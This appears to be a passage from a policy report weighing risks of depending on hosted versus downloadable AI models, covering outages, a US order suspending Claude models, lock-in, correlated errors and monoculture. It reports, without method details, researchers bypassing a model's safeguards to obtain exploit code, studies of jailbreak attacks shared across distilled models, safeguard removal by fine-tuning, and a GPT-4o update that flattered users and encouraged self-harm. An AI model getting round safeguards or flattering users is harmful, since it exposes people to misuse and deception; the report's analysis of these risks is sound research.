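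Nobody has established a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier, and that the other two companies gave no explanation. The public status pages of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and of the network company Cloudflare showed no failure big enough to account for all three outages. The overlap may have been a coincidence. Tauschek also suggests that people and software turned away by one service may have overloaded another. ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after Claude's, which fits both explanations equally well.

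Disruptions have probably become more common, though the available count exaggerates the rise. Ookla, an internet performance company, analysed 3.72 million fault reports that American users sent to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) explains that Ookla counted a severe disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports for the whole period. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of these, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

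Claude's total partly reflects its growth. It received almost no reports in early 2025, which kept its median low, so a fairly ordinary bad day could pass the threshold once it had many more users. Without Claude, the count for early 2026 is 12. ChatGPT's median is high, so few of its days qualify, yet it had four of the five largest disruptions in the data, including one that drew about 68,000 reports in a day. These figures don't measure how long outages lasted or how much work was lost. The loss can be considerable when an AI agent fails partway through a long task and leaves its changes half finished.

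Ookla's data include no self-hosted models, so they can't show whether users would have done better with their own copies. A hospital running a model on its own server can have outages too, and it has fewer engineers than Anthropic to fix them. Running an open model on a rented server doesn't remove the risk. In October 2025 a fault in one Amazon data-centre region disrupted services for more than 14 hours, ChatGPT among them. A customer running downloaded weights in that region could also have lost access to its model.

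### A provider's decision

Providers can change their terms whenever their contracts allow it. Christner (2026) reports in *Your AI provider just became a single point of failure* that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot replaced its flat monthly fee with per-token charges on 1 June 2026. Heavy users could then expect larger and less predictable bills.

Changes to the model itself can be harder to notice. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes "silent degradation", in which answers keep arriving on time and in the right format but more of them are wrong. One cause is a provider altering the model behind its service. People who hold the weights can keep the version they tested, which removes that cause but not the others. A downloaded model would still have the problem in Shelby's example, where a lender's model gradually makes worse credit decisions because the lender has started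 serving a different kind of customer.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer can see a provider's control over its model as a serious risk. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and its contractors. In court, the government claimed that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government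 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models once customers have deployed them.

Two courts reached different conclusions about two designations, which rest on different laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck one down and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

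The appeals ruling is weak evidence that Anthropic would have shut down a model in use, and the San Francisco finding suggests that the Pentagon had other motives. But any customer whose work a provider might come to disapprove of could reasonably fear a shutdown. If the Pentagon had downloaded the weights, Anthropic could not have cut it off or stopped it from using the model for the surveillance and weapons that Anthropic had ruled out. Some people would see that as a gain in independence, and others as the loss of one of the few outside limits on what a government does with AI.

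### A government order

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

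The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order prevented very little misuse, because anyone could already download a model with those abilities.

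The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for almost three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls.

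Customers got back a slightly different model. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Within days, some users were complaining that Fable 5 performed worse than before, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*. Such complaints are weak evidence by themselves, and customers could not check them because they had no copy of the earlier version.

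The immediate harm was probably modest, because few businesses can have come to depend on a model in three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do much more damage. It would also affect people who have no vote in the country that issued it. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". IAPP's *A view from DC* cites a Politico report that the order "unnerved" executives at American companies selling AI abroad, because it undercut their pitch to foreign buyers.

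Advocates of withholding weights see an advantage in a government's power to order changes to a hosted model for every user at once. The June order used that power. Whether using it protects people or cuts them off depends on how good the government's reasons are, and it gave few of them publicly in June. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. Such a law would make arbitrary orders less likely, but would leave customers just as exposed to justified ones.

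### Lock-in

Even if a hosted model never fails, leaving it tends to get more expensive as a business writes more prompts for it, connects more software to it and builds up more past work with the provider. Tauschek warns against assuming that models are interchangeable, and advises testing a substitute on real prompts, output formats, connections to other tools, speed and cost. Greenberg Traurig adds that before moving work to another model, a company may need to review its legal obligations, including its promises to customers, its limits on handling data and the rules of its industry.

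Switching costs weaken the restraint that an open model places on a closed model's price. The earlier limit, the open model's running cost c plus the closed model's extra value V − v, left them out. If s is the expense of switching, spread over all the tasks the customer expects to do, the closed model's price P must satisfy

P ≤ c + (V − v) + s.

In the earlier example, a switching cost of $2 per task would raise the limit from $3 to $5. The provider could also leave the price alone and worsen other terms by the same amount.

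Lock-in happens with open models too. A company that has adapted Kimi to its work would have to redo much of that adaptation if it switched to GLM. But nobody can force it to switch, because it owns its copy and its modifications, and it can change hosting companies without changing models.

### What a downloaded copy guarantees

Downloaded weights keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives an export order, but someone still has to run them. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to operate at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The operator also has to secure the system, update the software around it and respond when it breaks. The analyst firm theCUBE Research gives open weights 8 out of 10 for operational control, but cautions that an organisation without the necessary staff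 will hand the work to a managed service and become dependent again. That organisation would still have more companies to choose from than a Claude customer does.

A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. If developers stopped publishing weights, open models' lag behind closed ones would grow from about three months today to about 15 months a year later. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so future supply depends heavily on the Chinese government.

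Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop the releases, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may judge stronger models differently. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. In October the Chinese government proposed new export controls on AI, which CNAS sees as a potential shift in the government's long-standing support for open models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable.

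A complete halt to China's open-weight releases looks less likely than a partial one. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones within the country. They also note that publishing weights helps China cope with its shortage of computing power, which gives Beijing a reason to continue. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the October proposal as a reminder that Beijing can cut off the supply, not a decision to do so. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November, after the proposal appeared, fits that interpretation. But under a tiered system, the strongest models would be the first to become publicly unavailable, and those models keep the capability lag short.

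Many governments have a stake in whether developers keep releasing open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from existing open weights, 17 train from scratch and four do both. If developers stopped releasing new open weights, the 23 projects that use them would keep what they have built but lose a cheap way to improve it.

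Some critics think free weights are themselves a way to create dependence. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that China deliberately distributes open weights to expand global dependence, and has begun to make money from it. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it took years and billions of dollars. Sharma makes a similar comparison in Lawfare and argues that weights are useless without the technology around them. In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Centre for Future Generations warned Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

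These warnings are reasonable about future versions and about the chips and cloud services that a country might buy to go with the model, but they are less convincing about the weights themselves. Replacing a telephone network means pulling out hardware, while replacing a model mostly means redoing the work built around it. A foreign government also has much less power over a copy that someone else already runs. A customer of a hosted model can lose service overnight, whereas the owner of a downloaded model mainly risks missing next year's improvements. This difference is large for a hospital that needs its records system to work tomorrow, but might be small for an army or a company competing at the frontier, where falling a year behind could be almost as bad as an outage.

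### Remedies that keep the weights private

Customers can protect themselves without anyone publishing weights. They can keep a second supplier ready, or negotiate a contract that guarantees notice and continued support. A provider could place its weights in escrow, as is already done with ordinary software, so that a neutral third party holds them and hands them over if the provider fails. It could also license private copies for customers to run on their own machines.

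| Remedy | Outage | Provider's decision | Government order | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted supplier | Helps if the two fail separately | Helps | Helps unless the order covers both | Helps if the customer keeps its work portable |
| Continuity contract | Usually brings compensation, not service | Gives the customer time to move | Cannot override the order | Helps if the customer can take its data |
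| Escrow | Too slow for a failure that lasts hours | Helps if the terms cover the event | The holder may have to obey too | Helps little |
| Licensed private copy | Depends on the customer's own systems | Helps while the licence lasts | The customer may have to stop using it | Helps little |

A second supplier is the most practical of these for most businesses, but its value depends on whether the two suppliers fail independently. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If one in five of the first supplier's outages also takes down the second, the figure is over 17 hours. Outages can overlap when suppliers depend on the same company. In June 2025 a fault at Google Cloud also knocked out several Cloudflare services, because a Cloudflare storage system relied on a third party that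 failed in the same incident. Customers may also overload a backup supplier if thousands of them switch to it at once.

Tauschek therefore recommends mapping everything a model depends on, limiting automatic retries and rehearsing the switch to an alternative. These steps cost money, but they come close to what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior move, since they reduce the harm of dependence without increasing misuse.

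Contracts and escrow work better when access is lost slowly. A clause promising six months' notice would help a customer whose provider retires an old model, but it would not have helped on 12 June, when the order took effect immediately. Escrow also gives thieves more places to steal the weights from, and the customer needs enough hardware to run the model when the weights arrive. Escrow therefore makes most sense for a few large organisations that provide essential services and could run the model themselves.

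Financial regulators already require this kind of planning. British rules oblige banks and other financial firms to identify their important services, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that they could stay within it in "severe but plausible" circumstances. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025. Shelby argues that both sets of rules already cover AI, but that many firms probably don't apply them to it. The staff who check a model for fairness and accuracy seldom share records with the staff who plan for disruption, so a firm can approve a model without deciding what to do if the model becomes unavailable.

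Britain has also created rules for suppliers. The Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators then supervise that company. Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud providers to be among those designated. The regulators could then examine dependence that no single bank can see, such as a dozen banks that all plan to use the same backup provider.

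These rules work better for outages than for silent degradation, because firms usually define tolerable disruption in hours. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers would count as a failure. A British regulator can require a bank to have an alternative to an American model, but it cannot stop the US government from switching that model off. Outside finance, a small clinic or manufacturer may not be required to have a plan. A survey by the technology company Logicalis, which Christner cites, found that about 16% of organisations had no continuity plan for the loss of a key AI provider.

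## Correlated failure when many users rely on the same models

A backup helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails. Two AI services that never go down together can still make the same mistakes because their models learned from the same data. Researchers call reliance on one model, or on models with shared components, a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop that one disease can wipe out. People may take much longer to notice a shared mistake than an outage, for example when several hospitals' models misread the same kind of scan or every employer's software rejects the same applicant.

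### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose that each of n users has a probability p of failing on any given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is p^n. Now suppose that on a fraction r of days a common cause settles the outcome for everyone, so that either all the users fail or none do. On the remaining days they fail independently. Each user still fails with probability p, but the chance that all n fail becomes

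rp + (1 − r)p^n.

In this model, r is also the correlation between any two users' failures. Suppose five hospitals each fail on 1% of days and r is 0.3.

| | Independent failures | Common cause, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per day | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.00000001% | 0.3% |
| Expected square of the number of failures | 0.052 | 0.111 |

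If the hospitals failed independently, all five would fail on the same day about once in 27 million years. With the common cause, this would happen about once a year. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, because the common cause affects when hospitals fail but not how often each one does. Days with at least one failure therefore become rarer.

Correlation hardly matters if only the total number of failures matters. If five shops use the same model to write product descriptions, five bad descriptions on one day do about as much harm as five spread over a year. Correlation matters much more when losses rise faster than the number of failures. If one of five hospitals is in difficulty, it can send its patients to the other four, but if all five are, the patients have nowhere to go. If the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, a common cause more than doubles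 the expected damage. Correlation matters for the same reason when a user's backup shares the fault.

The example holds p fixed, which may understate the benefit of sharing a model, since users often choose the same model because it is the best. If sharing a better model halved each hospital's failure rate to 0.5%, the total number of failures would also halve. But all five hospitals would still fail together on 0.15% of days, which is 15 million times as often as five independent hospitals with the worse model. Whether they should share the better model depends on how bad a joint failure would be.

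### When a better tool makes the group worse off

Monoculture can do harm even if nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters judge independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

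If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's runner-up. If the algorithm has overrated that person, there is no independent opinion to correct the mistake. A recruiter is less accurate on average but would provide an independent opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms will choose whatever the other does, although the two would make better hires overall if both kept their recruiters. The proof assumes that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better when its rival has chosen less accurately, because better candidates are left.

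The proof considers an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm is indifferent between joining its rival on the algorithm and keeping its own recruiter. Write U_A and U_H for the expected value of the first hire made with the algorithm or with a recruiter (a human). Write U_AH for the value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used a recruiter, and so on. Indifference means that

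U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

The left side is the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used recruiters, the total would be U_H + U_HH, which is larger because the condition about weaker rivals makes U_HH greater than U_AH. If the algorithm were very slightly more accurate, both firms would adopt it and be worse off than if both used recruiters.

Under this result, a sufficiently accurate shared algorithm would still improve hiring. The result also leaves open how large the loss can be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, who co-wrote the 2021 paper). When every firm chooses its advice selfishly, the people they hire are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The three researchers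 call this reassuring, though a loss of half would be large. The guarantee also requires that each source be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, which a systematic bias could violate.

Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. He and Hedden point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Bias may also be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. They accept that a varied set of algorithms uses more information, but a single system combining them all could do at least as well, if someone could build it.

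The argument about jobs depends on the number of places being fixed. The number of hospitals that can misdiagnose patients or lose their records on the same day is not fixed, so the argument gives little reassurance about those failures.

### Shared data, shared models

Two organisations can have a monoculture even if they use different models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model will more often fail the same people. To test it, they divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than independent failures would produce. For two of the hospitals in the example above, the ratio would be about 31.

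The researchers trained simple models to predict facts such as credit risk and employment from German loan records and American census data. As predicted, models trained on the same sample usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Individual models were almost equally accurate in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The excess of shared failures was also much larger for individuals than for racial groups, so audits that only compare groups could miss it.

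Shared foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Those built on a shared foundation model had fewer joint failures than those trained from scratch on the photographs, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspected that the foundation model's much broader training kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one set of photographs.

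Joint failures also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. For both images and text, adding a thin layer on top of an unchanged model led to more joint failures than retraining all its weights. But in the text experiment, a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged led to about as few joint failures as full retraining. The proportion of weights that two models share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

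Bommasani and colleagues used models that are tiny by present standards. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested larger ones, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for a tendency to give way when users pressed them. Models that developers had trained in different ways from the same base gave way on different questions. This is further evidence that a shared base doesn't guarantee shared faults, at least in behaviour that later training shapes.

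Further training helps less when the original data lacked something. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance during training, which another run on the same data may avoid, from errors caused by the data. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group whose members need different treatment. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on that sample could fail the same people, because it contains no examples of them. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

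Open weights have one clear advantage here, because they give users more freedom to adapt a model. A hospital that retrains a downloaded model on its own patients' data adds information that the original developer may not have had, but adjusting only the model's tone leaves the original blind spots in place. Some providers of closed models also let customers train them further.

### How often different models make the same mistake

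*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets to test whether models from different companies fail independently. Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. A leaderboard on the Hugging Face platform supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of which had nine wrong options. For the third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and scored 450 of the résumé–job pairs by hand for comparison.

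The researchers compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. On Helm, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm agreed more often than they would have by chance.

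Some pairs of models nearly always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99.8%, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. A customer who used one of these two models to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

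Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement. On Hugging Face, where most of the models are open, a shared developer raised the rate at which two models' wrong answers matched by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. The rate rose by 5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Helm includes many of the leading closed models, and architectures there were often secret. A shared developer added only 2.2 points on Helm, but the rate rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A shared developer or architecture therefore mattered more than accuracy on Hugging Face, while accuracy mattered most on Helm.

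The most accurate models are the natural candidates for a reliable backup, but their errors also overlap most. This overlap weakens a common safeguard, in which a second model checks the work of the first. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants got no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. When all the firms used one model to fill the same job, they interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants got no interview. Some of these applicants were unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was an error. Firms that used different models from one company,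 or the newest model from each company, excluded only slightly more people than firms that picked models at random, so most of the improvement came from not all using the same model.

The results changed when the simulation limited each applicant to one job and each firm to one hire. Applicants who found work then got jobs they preferred more when all the firms shared a model, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find work, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest model from each company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the fact that their errors overlapped more than those of models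 picked at random.

### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Random guessing is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may choose the same wrong answer in an exam without copying. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and answer option. The excess agreement shrank a great deal and became slightly negative for some pairs.

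This correction can also hide a real monoculture. The method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own failures, so if all the models share a fault, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other companies, whose different answers showed that some of the questions were hard only for certain models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

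The researchers could not decide whether the models on HELM were a monoculture. They were more confident about Hugging Face, where the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to developer and model family than to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

Every model may misdiagnose a patient because the models share a fault or because the case is hard. Both are common causes in the formula for joint failure, so r is high either way, and the outcome for the patient is the same, but the remedy differs. A hospital can protect itself against a shared fault by adding a model with a different history, but when a case is hard for all the models, another one won't help much, and the hospital needs a specialist or a better test.

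People are more varied than models on at least some tasks. In coordination games that gave players no reason to agree, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's. Replacing many human decision-makers with models could therefore remove some variety even if the models came from different companies.

### Attackers and markets

A model's errors occur by chance, but an attacker can look for a weakness that many models share. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this danger by counting the different attacks needed to break a given fraction of a group of models. If one attack breaks them all, the group is a monoculture, however strong each model looks by itself.

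To study distillation in particular, the researchers compared groups of open models before and after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and then on outputs from a Claude Opus model, which is closed. An attack counted as successful if it made a model comply with a harmful request.

| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus's outputs |
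|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight more varied models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Some of this decline occurred because each model became easier to break individually. But in a separate group of ten small models, shared robustness (set at breaking 85% of the group) fell by 15%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Training on a common teacher had made the models' weaknesses more alike, and testing the models one at a time would have missed most of the change.

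Distillation can connect models that look independent to a customer. Developers of open models have trained on the outputs of both open and closed models. If the American government's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable is correct, a company that keeps Moonshot's Kimi as a backup for Claude may have less protection than it expects.

The experiment is more relevant to organisations that offer a model to the public, because one attack might work on all of them, than to criminals who download a model for their own use. Those criminals can remove the model's safeguards without finding a shared weakness.

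In financial markets, agreement can be useful or dangerous depending on whether the shared view is right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to trade in 64 scenarios in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. After removing each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, they found that what remained of the trades was more alike among more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs of models came from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, but it fits what Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

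If each trader's leftover behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between traders is ρ, the variance of the average of N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the term divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would have removed only about half of that variance.

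Ross and colleagues also simulated whole markets. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices stayed closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on the lower figure. Once models made up the whole market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline, though this partly reflects the models following instructions. A mixture of providers might not have helped much, since the commentary misled both Claude and Gemini models in separate simulations. The shared commentary caused the errors, and traders with downloaded models read the same news as other traders.

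In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, use similar mathematics to argue for limiting dependence on any single model. They want to do this in advance because monitoring cannot undo an irreversible loss. If many financial agents run on one foundation model, they argue, adding more agents does not reduce the shared risk, and the model becomes a more attractive target because one successful attack reaches them all. They add that each firm spends too little on preventing a failure whose costs fall mostly on others.

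The numbers are only illustrative, and the case against monitoring depends on the assumption that no review could stop the harmful action in time. A bank that holds large payments for an hour may be able to stop a harmful one. But the recommendation applies equally to popular open and closed models.

### Repairing a fault in every copy

A company that hosts a model can fix a fault for every customer on the same day, but a bad fix also reaches all of them at once. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 gave every user both better protection and more false alarms.

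People who download a model can delay installing new versions, which slows the spread of both repairs and new faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 organisations run copies of an open model and that each month a tenth of those still on the old version install the new one. If the new version repairs a dangerous fault, about 2,800 organisations will still have the fault a year later. If the new version introduces a fault, only 1,000 will have it after a month, and the rest can learn from their experience. A hosted service would have switched all 10,000 to either version immediately.

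The slow spread of updates therefore limits the damage from a bad update, but it also delays the repair of a known fault. The delay is most harmful when someone is exploiting the fault, because publishing the repair may show attackers what to look for in unrepaired copies.

A company that hosts a closed model doesn't have to update every customer at once. It can try an update on a few customers first, or keep the older version available for customers who have tested it. Many users of open models also rent them from hosting companies, which can update many customers together. How quickly a fault is fixed therefore depends on who runs the model as well as on who may download it.

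Modified versions of a model are harder to repair than unmodified copies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public models derived from four small open ones. Repairing the original model does not fix these derivatives. Someone has to repeat each modification on the repaired model or find a correction that works on the modified weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a correction that works on modified weights without further training, but the owner of each derivative would still have to apply it.

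When a flaw is found in a model, often nobody knows which of the models derived from it need a fix. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that developers often leave the links between models implicit and track them poorly. A company might miss a warning about a flawed model because it doesn't know that the model it uses was derived from that one.

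*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model can pass a safety evaluation that models derived from it would fail, since training on a few hundred examples can be enough to remove its safeguards.

Because nobody can recall a released model, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filter dangerous material out of the training data before release, which makes the safeguard harder to undo. Models built from a released model inherit its good properties as well as its bad ones. If the developer fixes a fault before release, thousands of later models will not have it, so careful testing matters more for a widely copied open model than for an obscure one.

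### How much diversity release adds

Release adds the most diversity in how people run models. If 100 hospitals use one hosted service, they all lose access to the model when that service fails. If each runs its own copy on its own server, a server failure affects only one hospital. A bad update also reaches fewer of them at once, since they install it at different times. In the formula for joint failure, r might fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 for these kinds of failure, if the hospitals don't all rent their servers from the same company.

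Release does much less to reduce correlated failures caused by mistakes in the model itself. If all 100 hospitals download the same version of Kimi, those failures are as correlated as before. If half of them use Kimi and half use Claude, a fault that only one model has reaches 50 hospitals, but a second closed model would give the same protection. Release helps only by giving users more models to choose from or letting them change the ones they have.

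Releasing weights gives users more models to choose from, including some they could not otherwise run themselves, but users tend to concentrate on the best ones, as American businesses have with Kimi. The number of derivatives also overstates the variety, because many are compressed copies or small adjustments of the same few originals.

Even when users can choose between different models, they get only part of the protection that independent errors would give. Identical models give the same wrong answer every time. On Helm, when two different models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. By the measure that Kim and colleagues used, switching from identical to different models removed about three-fifths of the agreement above the random level. The figure for Hugging Face is about two-thirds. These figures are averages over all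 pairs, and the errors of the most accurate models overlap more. If Jo and colleagues are right that question difficulty explains much of the remaining agreement, choosing different models will not remove that part.

Open weights add the most diversity when users choose different base models, retrain them on their own data and maintain them well. A large hospital network or a bank might do this. A small clinic is more likely to download the most popular model, leave it unchanged and forget to update it. That clinic is less vulnerable to outages than a customer of a hosted service, but it keeps every fault that a hosting provider would have repaired.

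Withholding weights therefore makes joint failure more likely mainly when it leaves many users on one company's service. How much more likely depends on which closed alternatives are available and whether customers use them. Regulators could measure the problem by asking firms which model each important system uses and which model that one descends from, whether open or closed. More simply, a firm choosing a backup can run both models on its own past cases and count how often they fail on the same ones. Kim and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards track such overlaps, since the leaderboards already have the models' answers.

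## Outside scrutiny and defenders' access to capable models

Supporters of release claim that withholding model weights weakens outside scrutiny, because the developer of a closed model decides how much researchers can see beyond its answers. A firm can count how often two models fail on the same cases by asking both the same questions, but researchers usually need more than the answers to find out why the models fail. Supporters also claim that withholding weights deprives defenders of tools. That claim needs different evidence, because a model can be examined by auditors without being available to defenders such as hospitals, and vice versa.

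### Which studies need the weights

Outsiders can do much useful scrutiny just by querying a model. Kim and colleagues used only models' answers to measure how often the models share errors. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how a developer can withdraw a faulty closed model. The case also shows that outsiders can find a serious fault without the weights.

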